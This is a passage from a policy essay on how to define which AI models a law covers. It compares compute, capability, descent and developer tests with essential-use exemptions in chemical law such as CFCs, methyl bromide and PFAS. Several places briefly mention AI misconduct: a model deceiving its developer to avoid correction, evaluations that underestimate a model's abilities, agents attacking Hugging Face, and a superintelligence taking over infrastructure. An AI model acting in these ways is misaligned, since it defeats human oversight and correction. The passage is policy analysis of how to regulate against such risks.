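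| Large translation model from another big company | Yes (5 × 10^25) | No (10%) | No | No | Yes |
| Outsider's fine-tune of an open model, made to attack networks | Yes if the open model's training counts (2 × 10^25), no if only the fine-tuning does (10^21) | Yes (70%) | Yes | Yes | No |

Every model except the translation model is dangerous by the regulator's standard. The capability definition sorts all four correctly, but only because the example assumes that everyone knows the true scores. The compute definition misses the small model and includes the translation model. The purpose definition covers only the fine-tune, which the developer definition misses. The descent definition does well if learning from another model's answers counts as descent, but it would miss a model that a rival trained from scratch to hack equally well.

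If the regulator covered every model that met either the developer test or the descent test, it would cover all the dangerous models, along with the translation model. Nobody would have to run a hacking test first.

### Capability has to be measured

A chemist can tell that GenX is a PFAS from its formula, without knowing whether it is toxic. Nobody can yet determine a model's hacking ability from its weights, so someone has to test each new model to apply a capability class, which is much of the work the class was supposed to avoid. The EU's ban on selling carcinogens to consumers has the same weakness, because someone has to assess whether each chemical causes cancer.

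A capability class would still remove some of the delay that contributed to regrettable substitution. If a law restricted a capability, it would cover a successor model as soon as that model had the capability. Each model would have to be tested, but lawmakers wouldn't have to write a new rule for it.

The tests can give the wrong answer, however, especially for a model close to the threshold. Suppose a model would succeed in 55% of all possible attacks of a certain kind, and the law restricts models above 50%. Evaluators try it on 40 attacks. The typical error in the score is

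√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points, and the chance that the model scores below 50% is about 21%. If the developer could run the test three times with fresh attacks and report only the lowest score, the chance of getting at least one result below 50% would be

1 − 0.79^3 ≈ 51%

With 400 attacks instead of 40, the chance of a single misleading result falls to about 2%. But realistic attacks take skilled people a long time to write, and evaluators can't reuse them indefinitely because the attacks may end up in training data.

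The evaluators' effort probably matters more than this random error. A model can do much better with extra tools, more time to reason or a little fine-tuning, so a low score may only mean that the evaluators did too little to bring out the model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous traits are also likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. There may not even be a definite answer to whether a half-trained model has a certain capability.

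They also warn that a law triggered by dangerous traits would give developers a reason not to look for them. A company that never tested for deception could truthfully report that it knew of none. This would be particularly damaging because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about frontier models.

### Presumptions and the burden of proof

A regulator can presume that certain models belong to the class before they are tested, and let the developer prove otherwise. EU law already uses compute to presume systemic risk, and the United States presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted. In the worked example, the regulator could presume that a model can hack if it comes from a large developer or descends from a listed model. The translation company would then have to test its model, but a model that succeeds in 10% of attacks has almost no chance of scoring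 above 50%, so even a short test would show that it doesn't belong to the class.

Models near the threshold are harder to exempt because their developers would have to prove that the models can't do something. A rule could require evidence from outside testers who had fine-tuned the model, given it tools and allowed it many attempts. A user might still later find a method the testers had missed, so the developer should lose its exemption if new evidence appears, as a reference model loses its status under the EU's Code of Practice.

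A presumption also changes the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. If an untested model stays in the restricted class, a developer that avoids looking for dangerous capabilities can't sell its model. REACH applies a milder version of this principle to chemicals through its "no data, no market" rule.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would move AI law part of the way towards this. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying them, which is less demanding than requiring them to prove that a model is safe. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for violations as at least $1 million a day. According to BillTrack50, the program would examine what systems can do, whether they might act autonomously and how close they are to superintelligence, and would run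 for seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to a committee the day it was introduced and has not moved since.

Putting the burden on developers has drawbacks. A large company can pay for a month of outside testing much more easily than a small one, so the rule could reduce competition. A developer that designs its own tests also has an interest in the result, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Independent testing would help with this conflict of interest, but only if there were enough testers.

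Some duties could begin before training. A developer might have to file a plan, secure its computers against theft and agree to test the model at set points. The capability doesn't exist yet at that stage, so the rule has to use compute, descent or the developer to decide who must do this. If the developer tested a model each time its training compute doubled, a run that went from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would need only about seven tests, since

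log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

It would also need tests after each stage of post-training. Early duties would cover harms before a model's release, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious attempt so far to restrict AI by capability is a bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack in his announcement.

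The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also qualify. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first part of the bill's own definition as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which seems a higher bar than matching it.

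The bill uses compute to set a separate, temporary pause. Stan reports that it would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

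The phrase "can easily be modified" in the sponsors' summary matters because a developer could otherwise release a model just short of a banned capability and leave its customers to add the rest. But the summary doesn't explain what counts as easy. A law could, for example, count any modification that needs less than 5% of the model's original training compute. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 with about that much extra compute, and R1 scored roughly twice as high as V3 on a difficult mathematics exam. Under such a rule, a regulator would have had to judge V3 partly by what R1 could do. The result would then depend on which modifications the evaluators thought to try.

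It is also unclear which humans a system has to match or beat. A model that outperforms an average adult in most subjects may still do worse than a specialist in each of them. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* objects to defining a ban by such outcomes, because a regulator has to act before the harm occurs. It recommends banning specific precursors instead, as nuclear treaties have done.

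### Precursor traits

The bill covers precursors to superintelligence. Del Schlangen wrote in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

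Schlangen's main objection is that the list covers AI that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, current frontier models have at least two of the listed traits. A supporter could reply that current models are part of the problem, which is why the bill would also pause advanced development. But banning possession of these models goes much further than pausing work on new ones.

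Some of the traits also need a threshold. Almost any language model can deceive a human by bluffing in a card game if a user asks it to. Regulators presumably care about a model that deceives its developer to avoid being corrected. Without a threshold that separates the two, the department would have to either ban nearly every model or enforce the rule selectively.

This matters more because violations could be crimes. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls "the corporate death penalty". Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, so an engineer might commit a crime by continuing a training run with an uncertain result.

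*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* takes nearly the opposite view of liability, arguing that a ban should not depend on the developer's intent because one mistake could end civilization. It argues that product safety law and export controls already impose strict liability for risky conditions. But it also insists on precise thresholds, because it expects companies to exploit vague ones. Inspectors would have to argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, whereas they can weigh plutonium. Strict liability for traits this loosely defined would punish developers for failing to predict how the department would read the law.

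### The debate over the ban

The bill's supporters mainly worry about losing control of AI. Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make AI more advanced if they acknowledge they are losing control of it. Casar objected to relying on companies' voluntary commitments, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

Some AI company employees agree. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, backed the bill because he thought nobody should gamble on superintelligence, which could turn out very well or very badly. Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support is evidence of concern inside the industry, but it doesn't show that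 the bill's definitions would work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, shares some of these concerns but opposes the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wrote on the day of the announcement that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people had better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what its developers intend. He also wants a federal AI agency, but he rejects a permanent ban by the United States alone.

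*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a restriction closer to what Marcus might accept. Countries would jointly postpone superintelligence until they had adequate safeguards, which could take decades. The Sanders–Casar bill would instruct the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. They worry that foreign developers would get ahead, a more serious concern under a permanent ban than under a reporting duty because American companies could never legally catch up.

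The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to a ban mainly because of the benefits that would be lost. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices for families. Casar also expects AI to contribute to medical breakthroughs and believes the bill leaves room for them. That is plausible for specialized systems, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, but less so for research that depends on the most capable general models, which the bill would pause. Castro's objection is weaker if superintelligence carries a substantial risk of catastrophe, because the lost benefits would then have to outweigh that risk.

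Marcus and Castro responded to the announcement before the sponsors published the full text. After publication, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". ABC News reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

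### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar began to promote a smaller bill targeting recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Schlangen reports that Casar posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR published an assessment of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

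Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was also planning a temporary ban as part of a larger AI bill.

Casar has not yet given a definition. When the podcast's host asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his September bill. According to Schlangen, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

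A ban could apply to models that can automate research, as the September bill does, or to companies that use AI to automate research. Banning the capability would stop anyone from using such a model for any purpose, including medicine, whereas banning only the activity would let a company sell the model to a hospital but not use it to develop its successor. The second version would define the class by purpose, and inspectors could check compliance by looking at how a company runs its research, without measuring what each model can do.

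They would still need to know how much automation was too much. Suppose AI does a share s of the research work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The research then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Research goes twice as fast if AI does half the work and ten times as fast if it does 90%, even though people still do the rest. A law that banned only fully automated research would therefore allow most of the acceleration that worries its supporters. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments also need time on scarce chips.

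A company could also avoid a threshold for fully automated research by adding a person who approves every decision without examining it. The research would be just as fast but would no longer count as fully automated. A rule might instead require a named employee to understand and approve each large training run, and limit how much compute AI agents could use between approvals. Inspectors could check the compute limit from the company's records, but it would be much harder to judge whether the employee really understood the work.

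### Britain's superintelligence bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that British lawmakers have their own superintelligence bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who warned colleagues that superintelligent AI developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He feared it could take over critical infrastructure and run influence operations.

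That argument depends on where the system is. A British ban could keep developers from building one in British data centers, but an uncontrollable system in another country could reach the same infrastructure over the internet. ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, is working with legislators in other countries to introduce similar bans there. Under the British proposal, as under the American one, it would be difficult to decide when a system has become superintelligent. A country with fewer large developers would also have less access to the models it needed to test.

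### The EU's banned practices

The EU has already banned some kinds of AI, and it mostly defined them by purpose or use. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
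- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- recognizing emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits, such as race or religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with some exceptions

A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, applies from December 2026. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

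These bans almost completely avoid the difficulty of measuring capability, because a regulator can enforce most of them without knowing how capable a model is. An employer that uses software to judge whether its staff are angry breaks the rule however well the software works. Switching to another model would still break the rule, so the employer has no reason to look for a close substitute.

These definitions can still lead people to change a system, or how they describe it, so that it falls outside them. An employer might describe its software as a safety system that detects tiredness, since the ban on workplace emotion recognition allows it for safety reasons. A police force might follow people by their clothes, as Veritone's Track software does, to avoid using biometric data. The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only where there is, or is likely to be, significant harm, which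 may be difficult to prove.

The ban on intimate images shows where a definition by purpose also needs a test of capability. An app made to undress people in photographs is easy to classify, but a general image model can produce the same pictures even though most of its users want something else. To decide whether the model's provider has done enough to prevent this, a regulator has to test how easily users can get past the safeguards.

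Defining the class by purpose works less well for the dangers that the state laws call catastrophic. A developer doesn't release a model to help someone build a biological weapon, and anyone who misuses it for that purpose already intends to break the law. For these risks, the regulator has to look at the model or the company that made it.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor entity-based regulation, in which the rules apply to the company developing AI, whichever models it makes. They compare this with American financial regulation, in which a bank's duties often depend on its size. Banks offer services continuously, and a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve products one at a time, which suits an industry where development takes years and a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous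 after it leaves the factory.

They argue that frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, because a company keeps updating its models, connects them to new tools and has to respond to new attacks. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" because safety depends largely on the systems around it.

A per-model rule would tend to miss risks that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a company's secret training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security. A company might run dozens of small models together, each below a compute threshold, and get results that none could achieve alone. It might also have a strong autonomous agent that contains no information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Neither would be especially dangerous alone, but the combination could be.

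One proposal's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. By the same proposal's count, five to ten companies in the United States are at the frontier. That group changes more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers would need to update the definition less often than one based on models. A high threshold would also spare start-ups and let regulators, who have few AI experts, concentrate on the companies that matter most.

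A company at the frontier would find a threshold of $1 billion in research spending hard to avoid. It could get under a compute threshold by training a model with slightly less compute, with little effect on the model, but it couldn't cut its research spending below $1 billion without falling behind. A spending threshold would also cover companies that the revenue tests in American state laws would miss, such as a start-up that spends $2 billion on training before it has sold anything. Companies might try to divide their spending between subsidiaries, so the law would have to count related companies together.

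The definition still requires judgment, because it counts only research that aims at AI with abilities comparable to or better than typical human cognition over a wide range of tasks. A company could argue that some of its work had a narrower aim. That dispute is probably easier to settle than one over what a finished model can do, because an auditor can read budgets and research plans, but it brings back some of the uncertainty of a definition based on purpose.

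A more serious objection is that a small developer could build something dangerous. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the rental price of $2 an hour that the company assumed, this comes to

2.8 million × $2 = $5.6 million

The figure leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips, so DeepSeek spent much more in total. But once one company has found an efficient method, another can copy it without paying for the failed attempts. The outsider in the worked example spends even less, because it starts from an open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want entity-based regulation to be the only kind, so it could be combined with a rule that also covers the descendants of listed models.

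Large companies may object that this approach would put the developer of the harmless translation model in the regulated group because of its budget. The burden would depend on the duties. Securing its research and reporting serious incidents would be a modest burden, but if every model needed the department's approval, the company would have to wait for permission to release something with almost no capacity for harm. Regulators could avoid this by applying company-wide duties to everyone in the group and requiring approval only for models that have, or might have, a restricted capability.

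Entity-based regulation can't replace capability tests, because it determines which companies regulators inspect but not what those companies may release. Its main advantage is that the duty to test doesn't depend on the results. A company above the spending threshold has to look for dangerous capabilities whether or not it expects to find them, and it can't avoid regulation by declining to test.

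## Essential use: exemptions from chemical bans

A class-based restriction covers useful products along with harmful ones. A ban on all PFAS would apply to the coatings on both frying pans and catheters, though most people would much rather give up coated pans than coated catheters. Chemical regulators can treat the two differently by exempting essential uses, which are those that society needs and that have no acceptable alternative.

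The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. Its member governments set out the test in 1992, in Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use of a banned substance is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
- There is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

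A hairspray fails the first condition even if nothing else works as well, and a medicine fails the second once a good substitute is on sale. Even when a use meets both conditions, companies may make more of the substance only if existing or recycled stocks can't meet the need and users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions.

### How governments grant an exemption

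Under the treaty, a company's government, not the company itself, nominates a use for exemption. It must do so at least nine months before the annual meeting that decides on it (six months for halons, which are firefighting gases). A standing group of experts, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, then recommends how much of the substance to allow, for how long and with what controls on emissions. It also recommends steps to make alternatives available as soon as possible.

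The member governments make the final decision. They approve a number of tonnes for a particular year, so the exemption lapses unless the requesting government applies again. The panel also has to report which earlier exemptions no longer qualify.

### CFCs in asthma inhalers

Developed countries phased out CFCs for most purposes in 1996. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel each dose of medicine into the lungs, and according to VATIS Update's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*, CFC-free replacements were not yet available. Governments approved about 13,900 tonnes of CFCs for essential uses that year, mostly for inhalers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* shows they approved 258 tonnes for 2015 and none after.

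The decline was uneven. Approvals rose from about 6,800 tonnes in 2001 to 7,700 in 2004, then fell by more than half the next year. They rose again in 2010, from 682 tonnes to 2,488. The country figures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* show that developing countries, whose own phase-out had just taken effect, accounted for the whole increase. Without them, the total would have fallen to 424 tonnes.

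These figures are upper limits, and actual use was lower. An industry article, *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols* (2015), estimates that inhalers used about 10,000 tonnes in 1997, when governments had approved about 13,500, and about 300 in 2013, when they had approved about 700. Other uses explain a little of the gap, since Russia also had an exemption for its aerospace industry.

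The inhaler exemption ended because CFC inhalers no longer met the second condition. In 2013 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol noted that CFCs for inhalers don't qualify where feasible and acceptable alternatives are available. By 2016, affordable CFC-free versions of every inhaled treatment were on sale worldwide. Most of them used an HFC, a greenhouse gas, so ending the exemption shifted some of the environmental harm from the ozone layer to the climate.

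### Methyl bromide

Farmers treated soil with methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests and weeds before planting. Others used it to fumigate mills, warehouses and stored food. Because it damages the ozone layer, the treaty required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

Governments created a separate "critical use" exemption for methyl bromide, with a different first condition. Under the wording quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is critical if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption", even if nobody's health or safety is at stake. The second condition resembles the one for essential uses, but an alternative counts only if it also suits the applicant's crops and circumstances.

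The table compares the amounts governments approved in every second year of each exemption. The methyl bromide figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) and, for 2025, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

| Year of exemption | CFCs, essential uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide, critical uses (tonnes) |
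|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13,870 (1996) | 16,050 (2005) |
| 3rd | 11,989 (1998) | 9,161 (2007) |
| 5th | 8,367 (2000) | 5,255 (2009) |
| 7th | 7,134 (2002) | 2,343 (2011) |
| 9th | 7,720 (2004) | 611 (2013) |
| 11th | 2,039 (2006) | 745 (2015) |
| 13th | 937 (2008) | 290 (2017) |
| 15th | 2,488 (2010) | 117 (2019) |
| 17th | 908 (2012) | 70 (2021) |
| 19th | 532 (2014) | 53 (2023) |
| 21st | 0 (2016) | 2.85 (2025) |

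Governments set some of these amounts in detail. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* shows that in 2006 Belgium had exemptions of 180 kilograms for chicory and 59 kilograms for churches, monuments and ships' quarters.

The early exemptions drew strong criticism. The United States received 9,553 of the 16,050 tonnes exempted for 2005. Down To Earth (2004) reported that developed countries had won their extensions by arguing that methyl bromide had no economically viable substitute. Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) noted that the American exemption equalled 37% of the country's 1991 consumption. Because consumption had already fallen to about 30% of the 1991 level by 2003, the group expected the exemption to raise it.

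That increase doesn't seem to have happened, at least in new supply. American companies made or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005. If 9,553 tonnes was 37% of the 1991 level, this was

7,613 ÷ (9,553 ÷ 0.37) ≈ 29%

But the companies also had a large stockpile, which was 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 in 2005, according to the panel's report. The rules allow new production only if stocks are insufficient, yet the 2004 stockpile was bigger than the entire American exemption for 2005. The panel notes that the private companies that own these stocks might not make them available for critical uses, and that trade needs some stock in reserve. These reasons explain why the stockpile couldn't replace all new production, but they hardly explain why it replaced so little.

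Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for methyl bromide exemptions for 2005 and one for 2025. In the 2025 nomination, Canada requested 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where concern about groundwater ruled out the main alternative fumigants. Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting in June 2025, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

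### Why methyl bromide drew more criticism

The methyl bromide exemption lasted only a year longer than the one for CFCs, 21 years compared with 20. It also shrank faster at first, with approvals down 95% by the eleventh year, compared with 85% for CFCs. Its worse reputation comes mostly from how it began. Few people would object to keeping a medicine available, but growers could keep using an ozone-depleting chemical on grounds of "market disruption", because giving it up would have cost them money.

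The alternatives also differed. A few manufacturers could replace the CFCs in millions of inhalers with the same new gas once medical regulators approved the products. Growers needed a method that worked on their own pests and soil, was legal where they farmed and was affordable. This probably explains why some exemptions barely changed for years. Australia received about 29 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2023, and Canada's amount stayed exactly the same for six years in a row.

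The treaty sets no limit on a much larger use of methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which keeps pests from spreading through trade. Countries never needed a critical-use exemption for it. In 2024, 39 countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes this way, roughly 2,800 times Canada's last exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2025) put the total higher, at about 10,000 tonnes after a 25% rise, and said alternatives exist, particularly for pre-shipment treatment.

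The panel also planned to discuss whether some soil fumigation before planting belongs in the quarantine category. If it doesn't, growers have been able to avoid the phase-out by describing an ordinary farm use as quarantine.

### Applying the idea to PFAS

In the Madrid Statement of 2015, more than 200 scientists called for limits on PFAS. *Concept of essential use* traces how the idea then spread from scientists' statements into EU policy. In June 2019, EU governments asked the Commission for a plan to eliminate all non-essential uses of PFAS.

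A month earlier, Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues (2019), in *The concept of essential use*, had adapted the Montreal test for this purpose. They divided uses into three categories:

- Non-essential uses are merely "nice to have", so regulators can ban them even if no alternative exists.
- Substitutable uses do something important, but an alternative now does it well enough.
- Essential uses are necessary for health, safety or another very important purpose, and have no established alternative yet.

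| Use of PFAS | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ski wax | Non-essential | It makes racers faster, but ordinary wax works |
| Everyday waterproof jacket | Substitutable | Fluorine-free coatings repel water equally well |
| Surgical gown for short operations | Substitutable | A plastic-coated gown protects well enough |
| Surgical gown for long operations | Essential | Plastic-coated gowns may not be breathable enough |
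| Membranes for making chlorine | Essential | They replaced processes that used mercury or asbestos |
| Medical devices | Depends on the device | Little public information on which devices need PFAS |

The use matters more than the product because the same surgical gown can be replaceable in one operating room and essential in another.

A technical standard can also make PFAS seem essential. When Cousins and colleagues wrote, many airports had already switched to fluorine-free firefighting foam, but the US military couldn't, partly because its own specification required fluorinated chemicals. A regulator who accepted that specification as proof of need would have let the military decide what counted as essential.

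An essential use can still cause harm. Cousins and colleagues classed the chlorine membranes as essential, but waste from making the membrane material entered the Cape Fear River, as GenX did. About 99% of residents tested downstream in Wilmington had one of the by-products in their blood. Cousins and colleagues therefore wanted makers to measure and minimize emissions even where the use continued.

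### The European Commission's criteria

The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) kept the two Montreal conditions and explained them in more detail. Uses necessary for health or safety include treating illness, supplying clean water and making protective equipment. Uses critical for society include energy supply, defence, scientific research and the protection of cultural heritage. Using a substance only for convenience, leisure, decoration or luxury should normally not count as essential.

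The assessor first asks whether the product needs the substance to do its job, and then whether that job serves one of the listed purposes. For example, a chemical that an aircraft engine needs to run safely could pass, but one that decorates the seats would not. The assessor then looks for alternatives. An alternative can perform less well than the original if it still performs well enough for society's purposes and is safer over its whole life. If a use clearly fails one condition, the assessor doesn't have to examine the other.

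The criteria apply to the "most harmful substances", such as those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones. The list also includes very persistent chemicals that build up in living things and, provisionally, very persistent chemicals that move easily through water, but persistence alone isn't enough. A fluoropolymer that does neither might not count as most harmful, even though the universal PFAS restriction would cover it.

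The Commission's document has no legal force until lawmakers write the concept into a particular law, and no EU chemicals law defined essential use when the document was published. For the PFAS restriction now awaiting a Commission proposal, the EU's socio-economic committee supported derogations where alternatives are unavailable and the costs and benefits justify continued use, according to The Global Regulatory Developments Journal. A profitable product with no health or safety purpose could meet those conditions but fail the Commission's essential-use test.

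### "Currently unavoidable use" in Maine and Minnesota

Maine and Minnesota have put a version of the test into law. Both states plan to ban most products with intentionally added PFAS, generally from 2032, unless the state decides that the use is "currently unavoidable". Both statutes define this as a use that is essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and for which alternatives are not reasonably available.

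Maine's rules make the first part stricter. A manufacturer has to show that the product would be unavailable without PFAS, not just that it would work less well. The manufacturer also has to show that the product's absence would significantly worsen people's health, leave serious risks unaddressed or disrupt daily functions that society relies on.

Both states have already banned PFAS in some kinds of products. Minnesota's first bans, in January 2025, covered 11 kinds, including cookware, cosmetics and ski wax, and manufacturers couldn't apply for an exemption. The legislature had in effect decided that none of these uses was essential. In 2024, Maine's legislature in effect treated other uses as essential when it exempted medical devices, drugs, vehicles and semiconductors without requiring proof that each use was unavoidable. It also postponed the general ban from 2030 to 2032.

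Nearly two years after Maine passed its 2021 law, the law firm Mintz wrote that the state had already granted hundreds of exemptions. These were probably extensions to a reporting deadline, since Maine had not yet adopted its procedure for exempting unavoidable uses. Both laws will mainly be tested in the years before 2032, when manufacturers of thousands of ordinary products have to apply for exemptions or switch to alternatives.

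### Who decides what is essential

Critics object that "essential" is a political judgement presented as a technical one. People disagree about whether non-stick pans are essential, and the Commission's list of purposes is broad enough to cover much of the economy. Methyl bromide exemptions illustrate the problem, because the expert panel only advises and the governments that vote on an exemption include the one that asked for it. In 2023 the governments felt it necessary to say, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/15*, that all of them "should strive to respect the results" of the panel's work.

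The first condition can't be purely technical, but a regulator that weighs costs against benefits also has to decide how much a faster ski race is worth compared with cleaner water, and a single monetary figure can hide that choice. The second condition is more factual than the first, and it ended the inhaler exemption without anyone having to decide that asthma treatment had become less important.

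Industry objects instead that the test ignores risk. Keller and Heckman's *The European Commission Issues Guidelines on Essential Uses* says of the EU criteria that the only relevant question is whether a use is essential. Food Packaging Forum's *Essential use concept to aid PFAS phase out* quotes a critic who noted that medical devices and dental floss can contain the same inert fluoropolymers, yet Cousins and colleagues called only the devices essential.

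The complaint is partly right, but it leaves out pollution from the factories that make fluoropolymers. It's reasonable to accept more of that pollution for a catheter than for floss. The test works best after regulators have established that the substance does harm at some point in its life cycle. If they haven't, a manufacturer could be barred from selling a harmless product just because nobody needs it.

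### What applicants know and reviewers don't

A manufacturer usually knows much more than a regulator about whether its product could work without a chemical, and it has a reason to say it couldn't. The Montreal system puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If a government fails to show that no feasible alternative exists, the panel's methyl bromide committee can recommend a smaller amount or say it can't assess the request without more information. For 2005, governments asked for 18,704 tonnes of methyl bromide and received 86% of it. They might have asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut, so the size of the cut doesn't show how well the committee detected exaggeration.

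Competitors can provide better evidence. After a Swedish campaign group publicized PFAS in cosmetics, L'Oréal, H&M and several other companies quickly announced that they would stop using them. The Danish retailer Coop had removed PFAS from all its products by 2014. After that, a manufacturer would find it hard to call such uses unavoidable. Comparing competitors doesn't work when only one or two companies make a product, or when they all use the same chemical, and those are the cases where a reviewer most needs outside information.

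### Slow reviews and permanent exemptions

Case-by-case review takes time. EPA says each round of methyl bromide exemptions took up to three years, from growers' applications to a U.S. rule allowing production. PFAS have far more uses than methyl bromide did. Regulators can save time by grouping similar uses and rejecting the clearly non-essential ones first, as the Commission suggests, but they still need experts for the difficult cases.

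The effect of a slow review depends on whether the ban is already in force. Under the Montreal Protocol, the ban took effect on a fixed date and a user without an exemption had to stop, so a slow review mainly hurt the applicant. If a regulator reviews every use before the ban begins, as the EU has largely done with its PFAS restriction, a slow review keeps the chemicals on sale. A fixed date is safer for the public, but it can cut off an important use if the reviewers are late. Governments could reduce this risk with short-term permits for uses that are plausibly needed for health or safety.

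Exemptions can also become permanent. The Montreal Protocol now has an indefinite exemption for laboratory uses of most ozone-depleting substances, and its quarantine exemption has no end date either. Even an exemption that expires every year can become routine, as Australia's methyl bromide record suggests. In the Zurich II Statement of 2024, scientists warned against broad essential-use exemptions for PFAS.

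The inhaler exemption is the best reply, because a yearly limit and repeated checks for alternatives eventually ended it. The treaty also requires applicants for methyl bromide exemptions to show that they are researching alternatives, which makes it harder to renew an exemption without trying to replace the chemical. The Commission's criteria are weaker on this point. Under them, a time limit is useful "in most cases" and regulators "could" require a substitution plan.

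A sensible time limit for an exemption depends on how long it takes to replace the chemical. The OECD estimates that removing PFAS from a cosmetic takes between six months and four and a half years, and costs a large company about €391,000 per formula. A five-year exemption would therefore give most cosmetics companies enough time, but the makers of a new inhaler needed much longer.

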